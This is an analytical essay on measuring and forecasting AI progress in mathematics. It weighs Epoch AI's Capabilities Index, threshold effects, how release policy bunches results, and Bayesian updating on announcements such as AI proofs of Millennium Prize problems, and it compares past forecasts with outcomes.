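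On djbinder's ladder, 26 months separate multiplication from the Olympiad, and 16 months separate the Olympiad from the Riemann hypothesis. The second step took about 62% as long as the first, so progress sped up only if the second step covered more than 62% of the distance of the first. A ladder gives the order of the rungs but not the distances between them, so the same dates could fit progress that is speeding up, steady or slowing down.

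The year's three results on the zeta function show how much AI's apparent progress depends on the choice of measure, even within one problem. Claude's August result raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line by enough to close 44% of the remaining gap, but it did not narrow the strip where zeros could lie. The October result did not raise that share, but Leech and colleagues explain that it ruled out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, or a quarter of its width.

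### One interval, several growth rates

The growth rate over the sixteen months between Olympiad gold and the Riemann proof depends greatly on the scale used. One natural scale is the time a person would need to solve each problem. Willison (2025) quotes Daniel Litt, who wrote in July 2025 that Olympiad contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Nobody knows how long a person would have taken to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the table uses two values, one year and 1,000 years of expert work, at 2,000 hours a year. The last two rows use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single scale.

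| Scale | July 2025 | November 2026 | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time, if the Riemann proof needed 1 year | 1.5 hours | 2,000 hours | Doubling every 47 days |
| Expert time, if it needed 1,000 years | 1.5 hours | 2 million hours | Doubling every 24 days |
| Age of the problem | 0 years | 167 years | 125 years of age per year |
| Millennium Prize Problems solved with AI | 0 | 2 | 1.5 per year |
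| Index, best public model | 147.5 | 174 | 20 points per year |
| Index, Epoch AI's trend line | 149.3 | 168.3 | 14 points per year |

The doubling times of 47 and 24 days lead to very different forecasts. Over another year, the amount of expert work that AI could replace would grow about 220-fold at the first rate and about 40,000-fold at the second. On the age scale, a model would have to solve a problem from about 1735 by November 2027 to keep up the pace, and few unsolved problems are that old.

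The length of the formal proof is no better as a measure. The shorter Lean version of the unit distance proof has 14,831 lines, and the Riemann proof, six months later, has 17 million, which implies a doubling every 18 days. Starting instead from the 1.2-million-line version of the unit distance proof gives a doubling time of 48 days.

All these calculations also compare unlike events. At the Olympiad, two companies' models each solved five of the six problems, so they could solve such problems fairly reliably. The Riemann proof is a single success, and the model had an expert partner. A fair comparison would use the hardest problems that models solve without help at some fixed rate, such as half the time. By that standard, AI has advanced much less since July 2025 than the table suggests, because OpenAI's October model failed on most of the problems on its list.

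### Fixed tests and a combined index

A fixed test such as the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark removes most of these choices. But four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested scored zero, and a growth rate can't be calculated from zero. A zero also isn't very informative on a test this hard, because a model that could solve 4% of such problems would still have about a one in sixteen chance of solving none of the benchmark's 68.

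A fixed dollar budget also buys more as costs fall. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, then a year from now $300 will buy what costs $3,900 today. The solve rate at that budget could then rise even if the most capable models, run with unlimited money, had not improved. That is no drawback for someone who wants to know what AI will do in practice, but it combines falling costs and rising capability, two trends that may not continue together.

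An index covers a wider range of ability because it can use easy tests for weak models and hard tests for strong ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, introduced in October 2025, draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. A statistical model estimates benchmark difficulty and AI models' ability together, using cases where several models took the same tests.

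The index's units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In an earlier version that Epoch AI released with different units, the best models improved by about 0.6 a year, which Epoch AI described as the size of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That step is about 12 points on the present scale. Epoch AI also recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores can change by a few points.

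In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long private chain of text before answering. From then on, the best score rose in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted the line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, using data from 1 September 2026. To allow for uncertainty, it refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and added the usual scatter of models around the line.

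This gave a projection of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra. That is just below the top of the interval. The old trend line would not have reached 174 until April 2027, so Fable 5.2 was about five months early.

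A forecaster can extend the line into the future, which Epoch AI itself calls a "naive forecast", but predicting a milestone also requires guessing what score it needs. If building a major new mathematical theory needs a score 10 to 30 points above Fable 5.2's, models would reach it in 9 to 26 months at 14 points a year, or in 6 to 18 months at 20 points a year. The guess about the required score affects the forecast more than the growth rate does, and no benchmark provides that score.

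### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question directly in April, a month before the unit distance result. It used four measures of progress: the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the unusual machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, and the research organization METR's "time horizon". The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

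Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. To test how well each curve forecasts, Epoch AI fitted it to the early data only, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. It also removed observations to see whether that changed which curve forecast best, and prepared the data in four ways.

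Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best across them. Reasoning models had made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

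Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This matters to forecasters because curves that closely match over two years of data can give very different forecasts for the next two. The three measures that sped up also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have deliberately trained their models to improve.

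The date of the change depends on the method too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that METR's time horizon started growing 40% faster that October. Both dates are more than a year before the first credible AI solution to an open problem, and the acceleration can't by itself explain why the solutions multiplied in the summer of 2026.

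### How a steady rise can produce a jump

When many problems lie slightly beyond the ability of current models, a small improvement can bring a large number of them within reach. The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index makes it possible to see how large this effect is. It gives the chance that a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a describes how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that a company has 4,000 problems of equal difficulty, that a is 1, and that each new model is better than the last by exactly one unit.

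| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Chance of solving each problem | 0.25% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Expected solutions | 10 | 27 | 72 | 190 | 477 | 1,076 | 2,000 |

The number of solutions grows 200-fold while ability rises in equal steps. Across the first four models, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each step, and anyone who saw only those models would think progress was exponential. Later the growth slows because the company is running out of unsolved problems. If the 4,000 problems were instead spread evenly over 40 units of difficulty, each new model would add only about 100 solutions.

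Real problems presumably fall between these extremes. The Decoder reported in August that AI does far better in some fields than in others, so models will probably cross each field's threshold at a different time, and the total will rise more gradually than in the table.

There is some reason to think many problems did lie just out of reach. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026) sorted the results so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Once a model is good enough at connecting known techniques, it can solve many problems of that kind, in fields that otherwise have little in common. The small cost of a typical October result also fits this explanation, since problems far beyond the model's ability would have needed much more effort.

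### How release policy bunches results

The timing of announcements can create an apparent jump in progress even when neither ability nor the stock of problems changes. A company that solves ten problems a month may announce each one as it is solved, or announce nothing for five months and then publish sixty in the sixth. The yearly total is the same, but the batch of sixty looks like a breakthrough.

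Secrecy can also hide how good models already are. In the first round of First Proof, in February, amateurs and professionals using public models solved three of the ten lemmas between them, while Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. One possible reason for the gap is that the companies used unreleased models. If so, outsiders would have seen a jump from three to eight when those models were released, even though the models themselves had not improved.

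The index has the same weakness, because it follows release dates. No model that Epoch AI lists between 9 June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. Someone watching only the index would have thought progress had stalled, even though an internal version of Astra was solving OpenAI's ten problems during those weeks. The index caught up in a single jump when Astra was later released to the public.

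Where OpenAI has given dates, however, the delays were short. It published the local smoothing proof eight days after its models found it, and the Navier–Stokes proof within days. Delays that short can move a result into the next month, but they can't account for a steep rise over a year. One company's policy doesn't explain the cluster in late July either. The Algorithmic Bridge lists refutations of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture on 23 July and of the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture on 30 July, announced by two different people. Alpöge's Jacobian counterexample appeared a few days before them, and OpenAI's ten results followed on 1 August.

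### Why harder milestones run short

A record for the hardest problem solved can rise only while harder problems remain, and the Riemann hypothesis was near the top of most people's lists. The later results, the proof of VP ≠ VNP and the exotic sphere, were major, but both problems were less than fifty years old, and many mathematicians would rank them below the Riemann hypothesis. A chart of the hardest problem solved so far would therefore be flat after 20 November, however quickly the models were improving.

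The list of Millennium Prize Problems also has few unsolved problems left for measuring progress. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts two solved with the help of AI this year, which leaves four of the seven unsolved. If AI solved all four next year, the list could not be used to measure any later progress.

Each famous problem gives only one measurement of AI progress, because mathematics is cumulative and "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". Go, which djbinder considers perhaps the closest precedent for what mathematicians are going through, allows repeated measurement. Go players can go on competing with each other however strong the machines become, and programs can also play each other repeatedly, so forecasters can keep comparing this year's program with last year's.

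Mathematicians can invent new problems, but these don't replace the old ones, because good problems are scarce. Tao (2026) compares this to a country that runs out of drinking water although it is surrounded by ocean. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything, and most such questions are either far too easy or hopeless. Tao describes AI as mining the good problems in a non-renewable way.

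New problems also lack the history that made the old ones useful to forecasters. People believed that the unit distance conjecture was hard because good mathematicians had failed to settle it for eighty years. If a problem is posed in 2027 and AI models solve it within a week, nobody will know how long mathematicians would have taken to solve it without them.

Future milestones will have to measure something other than a problem's fame, such as the cost of a proof, the amount of human help, or whether the model also chose the question. Progress on these measures can continue after every famous conjecture has been solved, but developers would have to disclose much more than a theorem and a date.

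### Acceleration, or a threshold

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from the autumn of 2026. Between June and November, the record on the Capabilities Index rose by 11.5 points, almost twice what the trend predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed, so the gain does not depend on one outlier model. During the same months, AI went from counterexamples and short proofs to the Riemann hypothesis, which does not look like just one of many problems that had been slightly out of reach.

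Acceleration is also plausible because solutions can lead to further solutions. Leech and colleagues count four other papers in the October release that cite the quasi-Riemann result, and Alpöge drew on OpenAI's October work for his own proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, adds that the milestones were not chosen afterwards. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most skeptical colleagues would have named AI solutions to Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He thinks events "accelerated this summer and fall into a crescendo". His argument is a good answer to people who keep raising the standard for AI, but reaching a milestone named long ago shows that ability is high, and ability could have risen to that level at a constant rate.

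In the two years before September 2026, the index rose in a straight line while the number of open problems AI had solved went from none to dozens. The case for steady growth is that this increase did not require ability to accelerate, because many open problems yield to known methods and companies were willing to try thousands of them. Under this explanation, the October release resulted from ordinary progress applied to an unusually long list of problems.

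One weakness of this explanation is the index it relies on. Epoch AI built the index from benchmarks that mostly have known answers, so a straight line on it need not mean steady progress in research. If the last few points on the index represent larger gains in research ability than earlier points did, AI progress in mathematics could be accelerating even while the index rises at a constant rate.

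Up to the end of August, the threshold explanation fits the evidence better, because it accounts for the sudden increase in solutions without assuming a change in trend that the index doesn't show. The two autumn records are the first sign since 2024 that the trend itself may have changed. They are a weak sign because recent scores have a margin of error of about three points and the growth rate depends on the starting date. It is 27 points a year measured from June 2026, but 17 measured from September 2024.

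The next year of releases should settle much of this. If Fable 5.2 was an unusually good model on the old trend line, the record in November 2027 should be around 182. If it was a one-time jump and the old pace resumes, as happened with the first reasoning models, the record should be around 188. If the pace since June continues, it will be about 200.

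## How far should one announcement move a forecast?

When a company announces a result, forecasters have to decide how much to change their forecasts without waiting another year to see whether the trend has changed. The answer depends on how probable the announcement would be if progress were fast, compared with if it were slow.

### Updating with odds

Suppose "fast" means that AI systems will do mathematical research unaided by the end of 2028, and "slow" means that they won't. Before the news, a forecaster gives "fast" a 40% chance. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of "fast" divided by the probability of "slow". Here they are 40 to 60, or 2/3.

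The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if progress is fast, divided by its probability if progress is slow. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

In the first case, a company announces that its model has solved an open problem and doesn't mention what else the model tried. The forecaster puts the chance of such an announcement at 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.6 if it is slow, because even a mediocre model is likely to solve something on a long list. The forecast starts at 40%, which is odds of 2/3. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, gives odds of 1, so the forecast rises to 50%.

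In the second case, mathematicians name one problem before any model attempts it, and the company promises to report the outcome. The forecaster puts the chance of success at 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. A success is therefore 6 times as likely under fast progress as under slow, and it raises the odds of fast progress to 4 to 1, or 80%. A failure is only 0.44 times as likely (0.4/0.9) and lowers the forecast to 23%. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark comes close to this case, since Epoch AI fixed both the problems and the budget.

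These probabilities are illustrative. A second forecaster might think a slow world had a 0.3 chance of producing the same success, which gives a ratio of 2 and a forecast of 57%. The two forecasters would then know that they disagree about how likely this success was in a slow world.

### What shrinks the ratio, and what enlarges it

Undisclosed failures make an announced success weaker evidence of fast progress, because a company that tries enough problems will have a success to announce whether progress is fast or slow. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of solving each problem if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. The company announces that it has solved one problem and doesn't mention the others it tried.

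| Problems tried | Chance of at least one solution if fast | If slow | Likelihood ratio | A 40% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% | 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 10% | 4.8 | 76% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% | 1.6 | 51% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1.0 | 40% |

If the company does disclose its failures, a success can even count against fast progress. In 100 attempts, we would expect about one solution if progress is slow and about six if it is fast. A single solution is therefore only about 0.035 times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, which lowers the forecast of fast progress from 40% to 2%. Five solutions would instead raise it to 97%. These figures assume that the problems are equally hard and that success on one doesn't affect the chances on another. Real lists don't fully meet these assumptions, so the actual ratios would usually be less extreme.

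A company can also choose what to report after seeing what its model produced. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Nobody had named the share of zeros as a target, so the forecaster should ask how probable it was that Claude would find something about the zeta function worth publishing, not how probable this particular theorem was. If the probability of finding something publishable was 0.6 with fast progress and 0.4 with slow progress, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, however surprising the theorem was.

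A company may also announce a solution that turns out to be wrong. For the problem that mathematicians named in advance, suppose there is a 10% chance that the company mistakenly announces a success whenever the model fails. The probability of an announcement is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 if progress is fast, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if it is slow. The ratio drops from 6 to 3.4 and the forecast from 80% to 69%. With a 30% chance of a mistaken announcement, the forecast would be 56%. A Lean check of the right statement brings the ratio back to 6. For most of the famous results of 2026, doubt about correctness lasted a few days at most.

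An old, specific target that people named in advance increases the ratio, mainly because success would be so improbable if progress were slow. AI's success also can't have influenced the choice of such a target. Williams notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the Riemann hypothesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the task given to an imaginary, dangerously powerful AI. Williams also quotes Terence Tao, who explained in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

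Suppose a proof by the end of 2026 had a 6% chance if progress was fast and a 0.1% chance if it was slow. The ratio of these chances is 60, so a proof would raise the forecast of fast progress from 40% to 98%. Trying several such problems weakens the evidence only slightly if the list is short. If a company attempted all six open Millennium problems, each with these chances, and solved at least one, the ratio would still be 52.

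The 0.1% is the weakest part of this estimate. A forecaster who had said 1% would get a ratio of 6 and a forecast of 80%, and no data can show which of two such small numbers was right. Levent Alpöge also took part in the proof, and if an expert of his ability can get a proof out of a weaker model, the proof was more likely under slow progress than it looks.

Forecasters can also run the calculation backwards, starting from a change in other people's forecasts and working out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify it. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed after the Riemann proof that betting markets put the chance of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. Moving from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, although that week's news also included the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Mowshowitz considered the jump an overreaction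 but thought the earlier price had been too low.

### The Olympiad gold medals of 2025

In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Greg Burnham, a researcher there, argues that the two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about progress because that year's problems were an unlucky sample. He doesn't quantify how much the medals revealed.

He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 Chen rated five of the six between 5 and 25, and the last at 50, a level he calls "brutal". Since 2000, only one other Olympiad has had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems have been rated 50. The 2025 contest therefore had no problems in the range where a moderate improvement would have been visible.

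Earlier systems had already solved problems harder than the contest's first five. In May, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model released before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when the testing project MathArena took the best of four answers, and it earned substantial partial credit on two other problems.

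Burnham then read the proofs. Problem 3 was the hardest that the models solved, but a person can solve it by trying the obvious substitutions, and the models did the same. On problem 1, the easiest for humans, the models wrote paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen explains in one sentence, apparently because they couldn't picture the arrangement of lines. On problem 6, which needed creativity, no system even found the right answer.

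He concluded that success on the five easier problems was an incremental step, while failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the new models had a 0.95 chance of solving the first five if progress was fast and 0.8 if it was slow, and a 0.9 chance of failing on the sixth if progress was fast and 0.99 if it was slow. The likelihood ratios for fast versus slow progress are then 1.19 and 0.91, and their product, 1.08, raises a forecast of fast progress from 40% to 42%. A correct proof of problem 6 would have had a ratio of 10.

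Burnham expected the contest to be hard to interpret, and wrote beforehand in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that it might give a sign of creative ability, "just not via the color of a medal". He also gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution. Two models then solved problem 3, but the surprise was mostly that this problem, normally one of the hardest, was so easy. An easy problem 3 was equally probable whether AI progress was fast or slow, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

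AI proved the Riemann hypothesis only sixteen months after the contest, and by then Quanta Magazine had looked back on the summer of 2025 as an inflection point. This is consistent with Burnham's reading, since he wrote that the new models might well have new abilities that these six problems couldn't reveal. His view that gold was within reach of existing methods also held up. Daniel Litt remarked in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that by January 2026 basically every frontier model had reached gold on the same contest.

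It would have been a mistake to treat weak evidence of fast progress as evidence of slow progress. A forecaster who started at 40% should have stayed near 42%, not dropped to 20%. In a comment that Willison reproduced, from the same month as the contest, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". He was right that it wasn't clear, but he added that the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome. Readers who ruled out a proof in 2026 because of his answer went further than he did.

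Burnham's praise for the models' reliability has held up best. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap, even though no computer was checking them. Reliability matters much more in research, where proofs are longer. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step proof is entirely right only 37% of the time. Raising the rate to 99.9% per step increases that to 90%. An improvement in reliability can therefore make long proofs possible even if it hardly changes a contest score.

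The description of the method also deserved more weight than the medals. Willison quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who wrote that the company's Olympiad model "thinks for hours", whereas earlier ones had thought for seconds or minutes, and that there was plenty of room to go further. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. But in 2025 outsiders couldn't run the model to check Brown's claims.

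### Rivals, share sales and embargoes

A company that wants good news before a share sale will search harder for something to announce, which can make an announcement more probable even when progress is slow, though it can't make a false proof pass Lean. If this raises the 0.6 in the first example to 0.8, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.1 and the new forecast from 50% to 43%. The pressure barely affects the ratio for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, because a weak model won't find a proof however hard its developer tries.

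Competition is the best-documented influence on timing. OpenAI acknowledges rumors about rivals prompted its attempt on the Millennium problems. It says it checked its Navier–Stokes proof on 6 September and then offered Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge a simultaneous release. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after theirs. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge would have preferred to spend weeks making their proofs readable, but that outside pressure made them publish early.

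Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI proposed arrangements that would have left Alpöge out as an author. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he apologized for one remark. For a forecaster, the rivalry's effect on the date matters much more than who is right.

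Financial motives are harder to assess. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in early June 2026, a week after raising $65 billion, according to Foley's *Notes from the Sidebar Summit at Nasdaq*. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Alpöge posted the Riemann proof the next day. OpenAI was raising money that month at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*, reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the round unplanned and said a news report had prompted it. In September, OpenAI had promoted Astra's mathematical results the week it released the model, according to Axios. None of this timing proves a motive, because there were so many product launches and financing rounds that an announcement on almost any date would have fallen near one.

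Some commentators doubt that the Riemann proof coincided with the share sale by accident. The Caixin column *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026) raises the question in its title and describes mathematical proofs as the most cost-effective publicity for technology giants that want to keep up the story of artificial general intelligence.

The dates don't fit this suspicion well. Buyers in the offering had paid $83 a share before the proof was public, so the announcement couldn't have raised that price. It might have been meant to support the price afterwards, but if so it failed. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares dropped as low as $76 the following Tuesday.

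Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, three days before trading began. He says he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing the proof and learned that "there was a constraint to respect". He calls the cynical explanation false and the timing "horrible". He doesn't name the constraint, but securities law is an obvious candidate. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* notes that in the strictest phase before a listing, even publicity designed to "condition the market" can count as an offer to sell shares. If that was the reason, the share sale delayed the news by a few days.

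The developers give other reasons for publishing. In its Navier–Stokes statement of 8 September, OpenAI said it wanted people to know how fast AI was advancing and what its next models might do. It also said it would not claim the Millennium Prize. Alpöge wrote that he could not live with waiting any longer. These reasons may be sincere even if the developers also welcomed the publicity.

Embargoes usually delay an announcement by days. OpenAI announced its 2025 Olympiad result after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind waited for the organizers to grade its answers and announced its gold medal two days after OpenAI. The order affected which company got the attention, but it was not evidence that either model was better.

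### Several results from one model, and silence

The ten results OpenAI announced on 1 August all came from one internal version of Astra, as Willison noted. If a forecaster gave each result a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied the ten ratios, the combined ratio would be 58, and a 40% forecast would rise to 97%. Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether progress is fast or slow. They aren't, because a model that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others.

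Each result should move a forecast only by what it adds to the earlier ones. OpenAI's unforced Euler result and its Navier–Stokes result came from the same internal model within days. Suppose the first has a likelihood ratio of 6. Counting the second as equally strong, independent evidence would give 6 × 6 = 36 and a forecast of 96%. But the agents working on Navier–Stokes also had the Euler solution to build on. If their chance of success was then 0.3 with fast progress and 0.2 with slow progress, the second result has a ratio of only 1.5. The combined ratio is 9, and the forecast is 86%.

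Results from rival companies are less closely linked, but they aren't fully independent. Alpöge drew on OpenAI's October results for his Riemann proof. OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from his and Buckmaster's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Claude Fable 5's solutions to five of the ten August problems are a better second piece of evidence because they came from another company's model and mostly used different arguments. But Alpöge tried those problems because Astra had already solved them.

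A developer's silence is weak evidence because it can have many causes. In the first example, the chance that a company has nothing to announce is 0.1 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow. If companies always announced their successes, the likelihood ratio for silence would be 0.25, and silence would cut the forecast from 40% to 14%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a company would keep a success quiet, perhaps to save the news for a product launch. The probability of silence is then 0.55 if progress is fast and 0.70 if it is slow, so the ratio is 0.79 and the forecast falls only to 34%.

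Such secrecy is common. Brown wrote in 2025 that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else does. A year of silence is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because a single policy of secrecy could explain all of it. Silence after a known attempt is more informative, but only if the attempt was thorough. In September, OpenAI reported no solution to the other five Millennium problems, but it had moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

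### Facts to look for in a new announcement

1. Who chose the problem, and when? If outsiders named it before the attempt, the ratio can be large, especially if the problem is old and many people have tried it. If the company picked it from among its model's successes, the ratio is closer to 1.
2. How many problems did the model try, and how many times? If the company doesn't say, move the ratio toward 1. If it does, use the solve rate, which may push the ratio above or below 1.
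3. Could an earlier model have solved it? If so, the ratio is close to 1. A documented failure by an earlier model, with a similar budget, raises it.
4. Has Lean checked the main statement? Until it has, or specialists have read the proof, allow for a false claim and lower the ratio.
5. How much computing and expert help did the model need? The more it needed, the more easily a weaker model might have succeeded with the same support, and the smaller the ratio.
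6. Has the same model already produced other results? If so, count only what the new one adds, which may be a ratio of 1.5 where the first had 6.
7. Was the company raising money, launching a product or racing a rival? This lowers the ratio for a minor result but hardly changes it for a famous problem.

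## Did forecasters expect these results?

A likelihood ratio depends on how probable a result seemed beforehand, and many people had recorded their estimates. They predicted AI's 2025 mathematics scores well but badly underestimated its progress in 2026, when it settled problems that most of them had expected to stay open into the 2030s or beyond.

### Test scores and benchmark problems

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

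Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated progress on some measures and overestimated it on others. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 88%, and the best model reached 81%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, respondents expected 62% and the result was 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

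The forecast for FrontierMath was close partly by luck, because Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the questions. On a corrected test, 2025 models would probably have scored higher, and the forecast would have been too low.

The errors also make the clearest overestimate harder to judge. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 293 people gave a probability for *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and the answer was no. Anyone who expected a yes was too optimistic, though perhaps by only six months, since Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected version of the hardest tier in June. Forecasters listed as one reason for doubt that about 10% of the questions were probably faulty. The true share was four times as high, so a score of 85% on the old version may have been impossible for any model.

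Forecasters also did well on unsolved problems over a short period. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 people predicted how many AI solutions Epoch AI's index would show on 1 May 2026. They put 63% on one or fewer, which was correct, 29% on exactly two and 8% on more than two. The unit distance announcement came less than three weeks after that date, so a forecaster could have been right on this question and still unprepared for the results that followed.

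In March 2026, traders on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, were more optimistic about the longer term. In the market *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem*, they gave AI a 56% chance of solving a problem from the benchmark's top tier, "Breakthrough", by the end of 2027. The Riemann proof can't settle that bet because the benchmark's verifiers can't check such proofs, so a trader could lose even after correctly predicting that AI would make a historic breakthrough.

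### When AI would solve a Millennium problem

In the first forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, made in November 2024, 73 Metaculus users put the chance that an AI would solve one before July 2025 at 1% (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*). No AI solved one by then.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade varied widely. In July 2025, the month of the Olympiad gold medals, the probability on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* was 31%. On a smaller Manifold market about almost the same question, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, the probability for the years 2025 to 2029 was 55%. Some of that gap may be due to how few people traded in the smaller market.

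The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks, answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. For 2030 the figure was 20%, according to AIgazine. The experts were more cautious than the Manifold traders, even though their question also counted AI substantially helping a human.

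OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, about a year after the experts answered. None of these groups had forecast that year specifically, but the table shows roughly what their answers implied. It assumes that the chance of a solution was the same in every month up to the end of 2029.

| Forecast | Chance before 2030 | Implied chance by 8 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, larger market (July 2025) | 31% | 9% |
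| Manifold, smaller market (July 2025) | 55% | 19% |
| LEAP experts (August and September 2025) | 20% | 5% |

Because AI was improving, forecasters probably put more of the probability on the later years, so the true implied figures may be lower. Even so, a single surprise of this size doesn't prove that anyone forecast badly. When good forecasters assign 9% to many unrelated events, about one in eleven should happen.

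Other forecasters predicted whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that might be. In November 2025, 230 Metaculus users gave AI a 38% chance in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). They may have been closer to the truth because they didn't have to predict a date.

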